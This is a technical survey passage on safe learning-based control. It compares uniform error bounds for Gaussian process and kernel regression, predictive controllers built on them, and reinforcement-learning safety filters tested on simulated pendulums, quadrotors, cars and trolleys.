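Large data sets have been a more practical obstacle, because the approximations that make Gaussian processes fast enough to handle them came without uniform error bounds. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues derived a bound for one such approximation in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (August 2026). The approximation replaces the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine functions, so the computation needed to fit the model depends mainly on the number of these functions and hardly on the number of measurements.

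Their band adds to the usual βσ term a margin for whatever the chosen waves cannot represent. They give an explicit formula for this margin for a kernel modelled on the squared-exponential one, and the margin shrinks as the number of waves grows. The waves repeat after a fixed period, so the theorem strictly covers only periodic functions. They show that the resulting error falls quickly once the period exceeds the region of interest by more than a few length-scales, and they chose a period 20% longer than the region.

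They put the band into the controller of Koller and colleagues and proved that the system satisfies its constraints for the whole run with probability at least 1 − n·δ, where n is the number of states. For a simulated pendulum with two states and δ = 5%, that probability is at least 90%. The controller explored about as well as one that used an exact Gaussian process, and its computing time barely changed as the initial data set grew.

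The new bound still needs a value for B, which Jagdt and colleagues set to 20 for each state. They estimated it from noise-free samples of the model error, which an engineer could not collect on a real pendulum. They fitted the kernel's parameters to the initial data by maximum likelihood and then kept them fixed, so the 90% figure also depends on that fit.

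## Deterministic error bounds under bounded noise, from 2020

If the noise in the training data has a known maximum, it can change the regression's predictions only by a limited amount, so the designer can allow for the worst case instead of accepting a failure probability δ. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) derives such worst-case bounds for the kernel model that gives the mean of a Gaussian process. The bounds require the RKHS norm of the unknown function f to be at most a known number Γ, written B in the previous section.

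### The bound without noise

Suppose first that the measurements are exact. Let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all of them. It equals the predicted mean of a Gaussian process with zero noise variance, and P(x) is the standard deviation of that process. Then

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(Γ² − ‖s‖²)

The proof treats the unknown value f(x) as one more measurement. To pass through it as well, s has to change by f(x) − s(x) at the point x and stay the same at every data point. The cheapest way to do this is to add a multiple of

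r(z) = k(z, x) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

which is zero at every data point and equals P(x)² at x. Its squared norm is also P(x)². The required multiple is (f(x) − s(x)) / P(x)². The squared norms of s and of the added part simply add up, because the cross terms contain only the values of r at the data points, which are zero. The new function therefore has the squared norm

‖s‖² + (f(x) − s(x))² / P(x)²

The true function passes through the same points, so its squared norm is at least this large, and by assumption it is at most Γ². Rearranging gives the bound.

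Γ² acts as a budget. The data use up ‖s‖² of it, and the rest limits how far f can stray from s between the data points. Take a single measurement, f(0) = 1, and a squared-exponential kernel with size and length-scale 1. The measurement uses 1 unit of the budget. At x = 1 the prediction is 0.607 and P is 0.795, which gives:

| Band at x = 1 | Multiple of P | Half-width | Range for f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
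| 95% Gaussian band | 1.96 | 1.56 | −0.95 to 2.16 |
| Hard bound, Γ = 2 | 1.73 | 1.38 | −0.77 to 1.98 |
| Hard bound, Γ = 4 | 3.87 | 3.08 | −2.47 to 3.69 |

With Γ = 2, the hard bound is narrower than the 95% band, although it has no failure probability. With Γ = 4, it is about twice as wide as that band.

Nobody can prove a narrower bound without further information, because each end of the range is the value of some function that fits the data and has a norm of exactly Γ. Maddalena and colleagues also prove that a new exact measurement never widens the range at any point.

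### Noise with a known maximum

Now let every measurement be wrong by up to E. Let s̃ be the smallest-norm function through the noisy measurements, and μ the smoothed prediction that a Gaussian process would give. The bound of Maddalena and colleagues becomes

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ P(x) √(Γ² + Δ − ‖s̃‖²) + E (|h₁| + … + |h_N|) + |s̃(x) − μ(x)|

where hᵢ is the weight of measurement i in s̃(x). The square root is the noise-free bound with a correction Δ. Noise can make the data look rougher than f really is, and Δ restores the part of the budget that this might have used up wrongly. A computer finds Δ by solving one quadratic program per data set. The middle term is the effect of every error being as large as possible with the worst sign, and the last term is the effect of the smoothing.

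If E is 0.1 in the example, the true value at 0 could be as low as 0.9, which would use only 0.81 of the budget, so Δ = 0.19. Without smoothing, the half-width at x = 1 is 0.795·√3.19 + 0.1·0.607, or 1.48 instead of 1.38.

For the trolley, with a wind that depends only on its position, the previous section used one measurement of −8 cm at the centre, a norm of at most 2 and a noise level of 1 cm. If 1 cm is a strict maximum, the wind at the centre is between −9 and −7 cm. Applying the noise-free bound to every value in that range gives the wind elsewhere:

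| Position | Hard bound | 99% band of Fiedler and colleagues, cut off at ±10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −9.0 to −7.0 cm | −10 to −2.3 cm |
| 0.5 m | −9.9 to 1.4 cm | −10 to 10 cm |
| 1 m | −8.0 to 6.1 cm | −10 to 10 cm |

With only one measurement the hard bound is clearly better. Large data sets favour the probabilistic bounds more, because independent errors partly cancel.

The new bound restores a guarantee without a failure probability, valid at every point at once and for as long as the machine runs. The noise can have any distribution. It need not be independent from one measurement to the next or average to zero, so the bound still holds if a sensor always reads 1 cm too high. The designer still has to know the kernel, Γ and E. Γ makes it possible to prove something from a finite data set despite Fundamental Limitation 1 of Zanon and Gros.

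### Tests of the bound

Maddalena and colleagues compared two versions of their bound with an earlier deterministic one by Hashimoto and colleagues. As the number of samples rose from 20 to 100, the average width of the earlier band fell from 2.14 to 1.41. The average width of one new band fell from 1.20 to 0.73, and that of the other from 1.35 to 0.74.

Near the edges of the domain, though, the new bands grew. When data points lie close together, the weights hᵢ can become large with alternating signs, and the middle term sums their absolute values. In a second test, with two input variables and 625 measurements, the average bound was 2.10 for points on a regular grid and 3.60 for random points. Adding 44 points along the edges of the random set reduced it to 2.66. A designer can also use the overlap of the old and new bands. The true function lies in both, and the overlap is never wider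 than the old band.

The function in this second test is a quadratic polynomial, and the kernel is squared-exponential. A short argument that is not in the paper shows that this combination violates the assumption about Γ. Every function in the kernel's space tends to zero far from the origin. These functions are also analytic, so one that matches a polynomial on some region must match it everywhere. A nonzero polynomial does not tend to zero, so the test function is not in the space and no finite Γ is large enough. The researchers used Γ = 196.1, which they obtained by fitting noise-free samples and adding a safety factor. This estimate would have grown without limit on finer and finer grids.

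By the same argument, the space excludes straight lines and sine waves, which appear in many mechanical models. This may matter little in practice, because the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. A designer could substitute one of these functions and treat the remaining gap as extra noise. But that requires a bound on the gap and a bound Γ on the substitute's norm, and the data provide neither.

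### KPC: a tube without propagation

In *KPC* (short for kernel predictive control), Maddalena, Scharnhorst and colleagues (2020) turned the bound into a predictive controller. Koller and colleagues' controller predicts one step at a time and encloses each ellipsoid in a larger one. KPC avoids this by learning a separate model for each number of steps. One model predicts the next state from the present state and one action, another predicts the state after two steps from the present state and two actions, and so on up to the horizon.

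Each model has its own error bound in every coordinate, so the possible states at each step form a box around the prediction. The boxes make up the tube. The controller tightens the constraints by the size of each box, and the last box must lie in a terminal set.

The theorem guarantees that any plan meeting these conditions takes the real system to the terminal set without a constraint violation, but it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. After one step, the controller starts from a new state and predicts the rest of the plan with different models, whose boxes may be larger than the old ones. A controller could still store the old plan and carry it out, as Koller and colleagues do, because the theorem covers the whole sequence of actions.

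Maddalena and colleagues also use earlier predictions to relax the constraints. Suppose the two-step model predicted at the previous step that the trolley would now move to between 0.84 and 0.96, and the one-step model now predicts between 0.90 and 1.02. The one-step box alone would rule out the action, but the true position lies in both boxes, so it is between 0.90 and 0.96 and the action is safe. This relaxation does not apply to the final box, which must still fit in the terminal set, so the next optimisation can still fail.

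Each of the method's models needs experiments of the right length, and its inputs grow by one set of actions per step. The designer must also supply a Γ for every model and coordinate. The theorem assumes that no disturbance acts on the running system and that the controller knows the present state exactly, so noise affects only the training data. If random gusts acted on a trolley, the designer would have to enlarge every box by their accumulated effect.

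In one simulation, KPC used a three-step horizon to control two concentrations in a chemical reactor. The three sets of models used 300, 400 and 500 data points. From every starting point shown, the reactor stayed within its limits and settled near the target. The terminal set was a single point, which cannot contain a box of nonzero width, and the researchers dropped the terminal condition. The theorem's guarantee that each plan reaches a safe set therefore did not apply.

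The other simulation was of a pendulum with a speed limit. The researchers used 100 data points for each of eight models and a horizon of four steps. A controller that applied the limits only to the predictions broke the speed limit, while KPC kept to it. This shows that the boxes are useful, but from only two starting positions. In both simulations the researchers set Γ by scaling up the norms of the fitted models, by factors they give as 150% and 300%. No Γ would have been large enough for the pendulum, for the same reason as with polynomials.

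### A formula that tolerates more kernels

The bound of 2020 inverts the kernel matrix K without any noise term on its diagonal. This matrix is often close to singular, so rounding errors can spoil the result, and for some kernels it has no inverse at all. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, avoid the problem with the bound

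|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(Γ² − c) + E (|h₁| + … + |h_N|)

μ and σ are the ordinary Gaussian-process mean and standard deviation, the hᵢ are the weights of the measurements in μ(x), and c is the smallest amount of the budget that the noise-free data could have used. The noise variance used in the regression need not match the real noise, so the designer can choose whichever positive value gives the narrowest band.

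This makes room for deep kernels, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before an ordinary kernel compares them. Reed and colleagues tested both kinds on several simulated systems. The table gives averages over 10,000 points, added up over all outputs:

| System and kernel | Actual error | Their hard bound | Bound of Hashimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 states, squared-exponential | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
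| Linear, 2 states, deep | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Car, 5 states, squared-exponential | 0.51 | 10.33 | 11.7 |
| Car, 5 states, deep | 0.06 | 1.48 | 1.54 |

The improvement over the older bound is large for the linear system and small for the car. With a smaller noise variance in the regression, the car's bound with the ordinary kernel was 13.0, worse than the older bound. In all four rows, the hard bound is between 9 and 25 times the actual error.

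Deep kernels give much narrower bands, but the assumption behind them is harder to defend. If the network maps two states to the same output, every function in the kernel's space has equal values at those states, so a true function that differs between them is not in the space. Reed and colleagues use the same norm bound as for the ordinary kernel and argue, but do not prove, that it is reasonable to expect the bound to hold if the network is well trained.

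### The narrowest possible hard bound

A formula that adds up separate worst cases can give too large a bound, because those cases may be impossible together. In the example with f(0) measured as 1 ± 0.1, the 2020 formula gives an upper bound of 2.09 for f(1). It combines the budget left when f(0) is 0.9, which is the largest, with the prediction when f(0) is 1.1, which is the highest. The true maximum of f(1) is 2.00, reached when f(0) = 1.1.

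Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, compute this true maximum in general. They ask for the largest value f(x) can take over all functions that respect Γ and fit the data within the noise limits. The answer has the familiar form of a Gaussian-process band. For a single output and separate limits on each measurement, the upper limit is

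μ(x) + β σ(x), with β² = Γ² + E²/σ₁² + … + E²/σ_N² − yᵀ (K + D)⁻¹ y

where D has σ₁², …, σ_N² on its diagonal, and μ and σ come from a regression with these noise variances. The σᵢ do not describe the real noise. They are free positive numbers, and every choice gives a valid upper limit. Minimising over them gives the narrowest one, and the researchers prove that any point where the slope is zero is the global minimum.

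With one measurement there is only one such number. Setting it to 0.1, the size of the noise, reproduces the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues and puts f(1) between −1.00 and 2.20. Setting it to 0.2 raises the lower limit to −0.87, and setting it to 0.75 reduces the upper limit to 2.00. These are the best possible limits, to two decimals. Because the two limits need different values, an algorithm has to search for each one separately at every point.

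The bounds by Hashimoto and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues are special cases of the new theorem with fixed values of σᵢ. The theorem also includes two optimal bounds as special cases, one by Scharnhorst and colleagues for separate limits on each error and one by Lahr and colleagues for a limit on the total energy of the noise. It also covers functions with several outputs and noise limits that link those outputs.

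The researchers tested this on a simulated quadrotor, learning how its acceleration in two directions depends on its tilt. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4 units horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The new bound can use the ellipse these limits define, while the older methods have to assume 4 units in every direction. In the table, an excess of 0 means the narrowest possible bound, and 1 means a bound no better than the one Γ gives without data.

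| Method | Noise limit | Excess, 100 data points | Time | Excess, 1,000 data points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | ellipse | 0 | 0.66 s | 0 | 303 s |
| New bound, 100 gradient steps | ellipse | 0.00 | 1.46 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Iterative method of Scharnhorst and colleagues | uniform | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Closed formula of 2024 | uniform | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

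The closed formula by Reed and colleagues is by far the fastest on the larger data set, but it loses most of the information the data could provide. With 100 data points, its excess reached 2.09 at its worst point, where ignoring the data would have been better. The iterative method performs very well for its speed, and its remaining excess comes from the cruder description of the wind. With the same uniform noise limit and 1,000 data points, the new method had an excess of 0.37 after 100 steps, about twice that of the iterative method.

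Most of these computation times are too long for a controller that needs a bound at every planned state several times a second. Lahr and colleagues suggest optimising the σᵢ together with the plan. Any choice of the σᵢ gives a valid bound, so the bound would still hold if the controller stopped optimising early. They leave this to future work, so the gain in control performance is unknown.

### The objection that hard bounds are too cautious

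Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues argued in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (May 2026) that deterministic bounds tend to be overly conservative and that designers should use what they know about the noise distribution. Their probabilistic bounds separate uncertainty about the function from the effect of the noise, and fit the noise term to the type of noise. They cover bounded noise, noise with tails like a normal distribution's, noise with somewhat heavier tails, and noise for which only the variance is known. One version allows correlated errors if the designer can bound the correlations.

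How much caution a hard bound adds depends on whether the real noise reaches its stated limit. Suppose the trolley stands still and measures the wind 100 times, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 cm. The true wind is within 1 cm of both the highest and the lowest reading, which on average narrows it to ±0.02 cm. The usual 95% interval around the mean is ±0.11 cm, so the hard bound is tighter. If the errors never exceed 0.5 cm but the designer still allows for 1 cm, the hard bound is ±0.51 cm and more readings would barely shrink it, while the 95% interval narrows to ±0.06 cm.

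The simple formulas are more pessimistic. If a prediction averages n measurements equally, the noise term in Reed and colleagues' formula is E for any n. In Teutsch and colleagues' simplest bound for bounded noise, the term is βE/√n plus a small allowance for the gaps between grid points. With δ = 5% and a grid of ten million points, β is 6.4, so Teutsch and colleagues' probabilistic term is larger than Reed and colleagues' term until about 41 measurements contribute, and smaller after that.

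Reed and colleagues derived both a hard bound and a probabilistic one, and comparing them provides some evidence for the objection. For the five-state car with the ordinary kernel, the probabilistic bound averaged 5.60 and the hard bound 10.33. For a pendulum under random disturbances, the probabilistic bound certified a 99.9% probability of safety over ten steps, with 95% confidence in the model. The values they report for the hard bound give only 23%, and those for the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues give no guarantee.

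But this comparison unfairly favours the probabilistic bound, because its 95% probability applies to each state separately, whereas the certificate requires the model to be right at all states at once. Teutsch and colleagues criticise it for this reason, and their own bounds are uniform. At δ = 5%, going from one point to ten million grid points raises the multiplier of the noise term from 2.7 to 6.4.

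Their main experiments compare the new bounds only with other probabilistic ones. In a simulated control task, a controller had to find an action that satisfied a safety constraint despite an unknown term in the dynamics. With 1,000 data points, the controller found such an action from more states, and at lower cost, when it used the new bound than when it used the bounds of Abbasi-Yadkori or of Fiedler and colleagues. With few data points, the bound of Fiedler and colleagues was slightly better. These experiments do not measure how much a designer would gain by giving up a hard guarantee.

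The gain also depends on knowing the noise well. In a version of the task with heavier-tailed noise, the bound for that type of noise allowed a safe action from 71.6% of the test states, while the bound that uses only the variance never allowed one. All these bounds assume that the designer knows the average error, so an undetected sensor offset would invalidate them. They also need the kernel and the norm bound, just as the hard bounds do, so the choice between the two kinds affects only the part of the band that comes from noise. Where data are scarce, most of the width comes from Γ, and a better noise model hardly helps.

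### A learned plan beside a robust one

A designer who does not trust any value of Γ can keep the learned model out of the safety argument. Aswani and colleagues, for example, used their learned model only in the cost. *A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning* (Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea with a controller that computes two plans at once. The robust plan uses the nominal model and constraints tightened for a fixed disturbance set W. The performance plan uses the nominal model plus a learned correction, such as the mean of a Gaussian process, with its own, possibly looser constraints. Both plans start from the same state and, as in the controller of Koller and colleagues, must begin with the same action.

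Aswani and colleagues used a single sequence of actions for both predictions, so the whole sequence had to satisfy the robust constraints. Here the two plans must share only the first action and can differ after that. For example, a merging car can plan to enter a gap while its robust plan falls back behind it.

As before, the robust controller always has a next plan if every disturbance lies in W, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. Geurts and colleagues also need a feasible performance plan, so they assume that the learned correction lies in W and that the performance constraints are no tighter than the robust ones, and reuse the robust actions for the performance plan.

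That last step does not quite follow from the assumptions. Suppose the robust plan takes the trolley to its limit of 0.9, and the learned model predicts that wind will push it another 5 cm in the same direction. The same action then takes the trolley to 0.95 in the performance plan, which breaks the limit if that plan must also stay below 0.9. A second version of their scheme avoids this by letting the performance plan exceed its limits at a penalty. That plan then always has a solution, even if the learned correction lies outside W. The limits on the robust plan remain strict.

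In a simulated lane merge, the scheme performed better than the robust controller alone and, unlike the Gaussian-process controller alone, had a safety guarantee. The guarantee requires no kernel, no norm bound and no model of the noise beyond W. But because W is fixed, some of the old conservatism remains, and the trolley still gets no further than 0.82 against a steady wind of −8 cm.

A hard error bound could reduce this loss. If the wind depends only on position and its norm is at most 2, the single measurement at the centre limits the wind to between −10 and 6.1 cm over the whole track. Using this range as W raises the limit on the next planned position at the right-hand end from 0.90 to 0.94. The new W lies inside the old one, so every robust plan that was feasible before the update remains feasible. The trolley's safety then depends on Γ again.

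## Benchmarks and experiments, from 2021

Experiments can test the assumptions behind the proofs, such as that the model covers the real machine's behavior or that the solver finishes in time. They also show how well a policy performs with a filter in place. Most experiments use simulators.

### Tests on real machines

Krasowski and colleagues' survey, revised in 2023, looked for methods that give hard guarantees both during and after training. The search returned 620 papers, of which 47 qualified. Only six of the 47 are marked in the survey's overview as using physical experiments: two with aircraft, two with vehicles and two with robot arms. None of the six is among the three general methods listed under predictive control, which include the filters of Gros and colleagues and of Wabersich and Zeilinger.

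Aswani and colleagues flew a real quadrotor, and Hewing and colleagues raced real miniature cars, but in both cases a predictive controller chose the actions itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* cites 2025 work by Bejarano and colleagues, which used a first-principles engineering model, as an example of predictive filters succeeding in the real world. The 2026 filters described below ran only in simulation.

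On a real machine, the guarantee also depends on components outside the filter. Krasowski and colleagues note that someone would also have to verify the perception system, because the proof assumes that measurements are correct within known noise bounds. For the model, they recommend conformance checking, which tests whether a simplified model with a disturbance term can reproduce all the recorded behaviour of the real system. This leaves the same gap as the disturbance sets of Zanon and Gros, because it cannot test the model against behaviour that has not yet occurred.

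### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of handling unsafe actions. When the trolley is at 0.8, for example, the safe actions run from −0.5 to 0.1, so a proposed action of 0.4 is unsafe.

- Projection applies the nearest safe action, 0.1. The predictive safety filter belongs to this group.
- Replacement applies a safe action that need not be close to the proposal. It can draw one at random from the safe range or use a backup controller, which for the trolley would apply −0.5·0.8 = −0.4.
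- Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. If there is a finite list of actions, the algorithm removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, the researchers rescale the full range to the safe one.

Their rescaling requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the trolley, it could use only actions from −0.1 to 0.1, so the proposed 0.4 would become 0.08, and the policy could no longer move the trolley quickly away from the end of the track.

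To give all three methods the same safe set, the researchers computed one in advance with an algorithm that Schäfer and colleagues published in 2023. It is a robust control invariant set, which means that from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside it whatever the disturbance. The filter then needs to look only one step ahead. If the inequalities C x ≤ q describe the safe set, and the possible next states have centre c and extend from it along the columns of a matrix G, an action is safe exactly when

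C c + |C G| 1 ≤ q

where 1 is a vector of ones. For the trolley this reduces to |x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 1. Writing the set as inequalities takes too much computation for systems with many states, which limits this method to small ones.

The main test system was a simulated quadrotor with six states and two actions that moves in a vertical plane. It had to hover at a fixed point while random accelerations of up to 0.1 metres per second squared pushed it in each direction. The other system was an inverted pendulum. The researchers trained five learning algorithms for 200,000 steps on the quadrotor and 60,000 on the pendulum, with ten random seeds for each configuration.

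### Results of the benchmark

No provably safe method violated a constraint in either task. The table shows results for quadrotor policies trained with four of the algorithms: TD3, SAC and two versions of PPO. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

| Algorithm | Unfiltered: reward | Unfiltered: violation rate | Projection: reward | Projection: interventions | Random replacement: reward | Random replacement: interventions |
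|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 94% | −0.31 | 47% | −0.39 | 23% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0% | −0.34 | 46% | −0.13 | 2% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.25 | 26% | −0.19 | 12% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 96% | −0.20 | 52% | −0.15 | 5% |

The safety proof assumes that disturbances stay within a given set, and the simulator drew its disturbances from that same set. The absence of violations therefore shows that the researchers implemented the filters correctly, but it does not test the disturbance bound.

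Random replacement performed better than projection and masking on average across all five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues do not recommend projection unless the designer already has a predictive controller or a control barrier function. Projection places the action on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors can then leave the optimisation without a solution. The researchers suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary instead.

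This advice does not transfer directly to predictive filters, because random replacement requires the range of safe actions and a predictive filter finds only one plan. The filter could replace unsafe actions with those of a backup controller, but in the benchmark this was hardly better than projection. Over the four algorithms in the table, the average reward was −0.27 with the backup controller, −0.275 with projection and −0.215 with random replacement.

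Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened raised the average reward for these four algorithms by about 0.03, with either projection or random replacement. For discrete PPO with projection, it also reduced interventions from 46% to 2% of steps. With TD3 and random replacement, however, the reward fell from −0.19 to −0.21. The researchers leave open whether such a penalty makes the gradient corrections of Gros and colleagues unnecessary in practice.

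The choice of which action to record mattered more. When discrete PPO with random replacement learned from the applied action instead of the one its policy proposed, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42 and the filter's intervention rate rose from 2% to 82% of steps. This fits Gros and colleagues' rule that the algorithm should compute the score for the proposed action. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but the replacement actions do not.

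The benchmark covers only two stabilisation tasks. One of them, the pendulum, hardly distinguished the methods, because even the unfiltered policies kept it within its limits after training.

### Recovery with a Gaussian process

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses replacement when the dynamics are unknown. At each step, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the system applied the policy's action once and then followed a backup controller for N steps. The prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The filter accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies in a terminal set for the backup controller. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

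The guarantee is that the probability of failure is at most the sum of the risks ε_t of each decision, so a run of 1,000 steps with ε_t = 0.01% is safe with a probability of at least 90%. For an unlimited run, the designer can shrink ε_t fast enough to keep the sum finite, but the margins then keep widening.

The proof assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the predicted distributions are close to normal. It also takes the backup controller and its terminal set as given. The ellipsoids come from moment matching, which treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent. Hewing and colleagues showed that this can make the ellipsoids too small.

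The ellipsoids are also too small to contain the state with the stated probability. Goodall sets their radius to z standard deviations, where z is the value that a standard normal variable in one dimension stays below with probability 1 − ε_t. For ε_t = 0.001%, z is 4.26. In the four-dimensional state space of a cart with a pole, an ellipsoid of that radius misses the state with a probability of about 0.11%, more than a hundred times the stated risk. The effect on safety is smaller than this suggests, because an ellipsoid entirely on the safe side of one flat limit keeps the risk of crossing that limit below ε_t. But the risks add up across several limits and all the recovery steps, and the calculation leaves this out.

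Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded policies were safe in every task. In one task with an obstacle, the shielded policy's average return was 22.9, compared with 34.2 for an algorithm that only penalises violations. None of that algorithm's final runs was safe.

The shield allowed violations early in training because the Gaussian process was not yet well calibrated. The safety theorem's main assumption, which nobody can check in advance, was therefore false in those runs at the stage when a real machine would most need protection.

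The hardest task was a hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup controller kept it standing, which earned the full bonus for staying upright. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its terminal set. The hopping robot's backup controller came from linearising the simulator's dynamics, which an engineer would not have for an unknown machine.

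### Neural-network ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so many reinforcement learning algorithms use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the noise. Where the networks disagree, the model probably lacks data. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, called UPSi, turns this into a measure of certainty. For a single state variable it is

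G = (noise variance) / (noise variance + variance of the networks' predictions)

If the trolley's gusts have a standard deviation of 5 cm, G is 0.8 when the networks' predictions differ by 2.5 cm and 0.2 when they differ by 10 cm. The filter rejects plans that pass through regions where G is below a threshold. This rule has the same purpose as Wabersich and Zeilinger's confidence map. Earlier filters with ensembles had no such rule, so their plans could exploit errors in the model.

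The researchers prove that, within the region of high certainty, a tube of ellipsoids contains every state the real system can reach. They assume that the noise has a known maximum and that the networks do not underestimate it. They also assume that the average prediction has almost no error wherever the networks agree. This last assumption is hard to check, because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

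In a first test, the researchers simulated a cart-pole system 100,000 times, and the tube contained every trajectory. They assumed, as the theorem requires, that the constants in the proof were known and that the model was accurate enough.

The version they used for learning leaves out the feedback and the linearisation error, softens the constraints, and treats the uncertainty as normally distributed. The researchers state that these simplifications "break the formal guarantees". They tested it on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a drone with 12 states, using eight random seeds. It led to fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter by Gronauer and colleagues, especially on the two larger systems, and the policies performed about as well as without a filter.

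These learning runs show safety only empirically and only in part, since violations became rarer but did not disappear. The optimisation also converges too slowly for real-time use, which the researchers name as a main limitation.

### A filter learned without a model

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter itself by trial and error. For a linear system, a predictive filter solves a quadratic program of the form

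minimise ½ yᵀP y + qᵀy, such that H y + b ≥ 0

where y contains the planned actions. P and q express the distance from the proposed action. H and b express the limits, and normally the designer computes them from the system matrices A and B. Here, reinforcement learning chooses H and the dependence of b on the state. The filter earns a reward for staying within the limits and for changing the proposal as little as possible. It runs a fixed number of solver iterations, of which about ten are enough in practice.

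After training, a certificate can establish that the filter is safe. Computing it involves a worst-case search, over all states in a given set and all possible proposals, for a next state outside the set. If there is none, the system stays in the set forever. Finding the exact worst case is hard, so Yin and colleagues suggest solving an easier problem whose answer never understates it.

The certificate needs A and B, so only the training is model-free. It also assumes that the solver finds the exact solution and that there are no disturbances. A trolley filter that allows planned positions up to 0.95 would pass this test, even though a gust could then push the trolley another 10 cm, to 1.05.

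Yin and colleagues tested the filter on three simulated systems, with 100 episodes per setting. The proposals came from a standard controller with added noise. For a cart with a pole, the shares of steps with a violation were:

| Task and noise level | No filter | Predictive filter | Learned neural network | Learned quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, 5 | 78.67% | 0% | 7.37% | 0% |
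| Balancing, 8 | 85.31% | no solution | 9.56% | 0% |
| Tracking, 5 | 23.31% | 68.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Tracking, 8 | 97.33% | no solution | 0.67% | 0% |

The new filter had no violations in any setting and needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step on this system, compared with 2.2 million for the predictive filter.

The predictive filter was a weak baseline. It used a linearised model of a nonlinear system and had no tube to account for the linearisation error. It also found no solution at the highest noise level on a second, linear system, a double integrator. Recursive feasibility rules this out if the model is correct, the terminal set is valid and the start is feasible, so at least one of these conditions probably did not hold.

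Yin and colleagues do not report a computed certificate for any of the filters they tested, so the evidence that these filters are safe is only experimental. The certificate would not cover the cart-pole system anyway, because that system is nonlinear.

### Policies with several distinct plans

A policy may have several reasonable options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A filter that stays close to the preferred option can get stuck if that option is blocked, as in the counterexample of Koller and colleagues. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) describe the policy's options as a mixture of normal distributions over whole trajectories. Their filter looks for the safe trajectory with the highest density under this mixture.

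Suppose a robot's planned movement is a mixture of two options, 1 metre to the right with weight 0.7 and 1 metre to the left with weight 0.3. Each option has a standard deviation of 30 cm, and a wall blocks everything to the right of the starting point. An ordinary filter would leave the robot at the starting point, because that is the safe position nearest to the preferred option. The new filter would move the robot left, because the mixture's density is almost 80 times higher there than at the starting point.

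However, the solver may miss this. At the starting point the density increases towards the right, where the wall is, so a solver that makes only small improvements would stay there. Jun and Joa acknowledge that their solver finds only local solutions.

They tested the filter on a simulated car with four possible parking places, in 50 scenarios with a wall blocking the preferred side and 50 without it. The car parked in 98 of the 100 scenarios when the filter planned one second ahead and in 99 when it planned two seconds ahead, with no collisions. When planning two seconds ahead, a filter that followed only the most likely option parked the car in all 50 scenarios without the wall but in none with it, although the car remained safe.

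Their first theorem concerns the choice between options, and their second bounds the loss of return in terms of the divergence between the filtered and unfiltered policies. Neither addresses lasting safety. The second theorem's bound is also not useful, because the filter's objective is derived by letting the spread of its output shrink to zero, and in that limit the divergence from a normally distributed policy is infinite.

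The optimisation also has no terminal set. It does not need one in this test, because the simulated car can stop from any speed in a single 0.1-second time step. Since the obstacles do not move, a car that has a collision-free plan now can follow it for one more step and then stand still without being hit. A real car needs distance to brake, so its filter would need a terminal set. Jun and Joa do not prove lasting safety, and their simulations were free of collisions under unusually easy conditions.

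### What runs without violations can show

Suppose that each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all stay safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate may still be as high as about 1%. Yin and colleagues ran 100 episodes per setting, and Jun and Joa ran 100 scenarios. Even if none of those runs failed, the rate could be as high as about 3%. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million clean runs.

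The same formula gives the number of simulations a filter would need if it checked each action by sampling. Goodall puts this at 46,000 for a risk of 0.001% per step at 99% confidence, but the formula gives about 460,000. The larger number strengthens Goodall's argument for computing the uncertainty directly.

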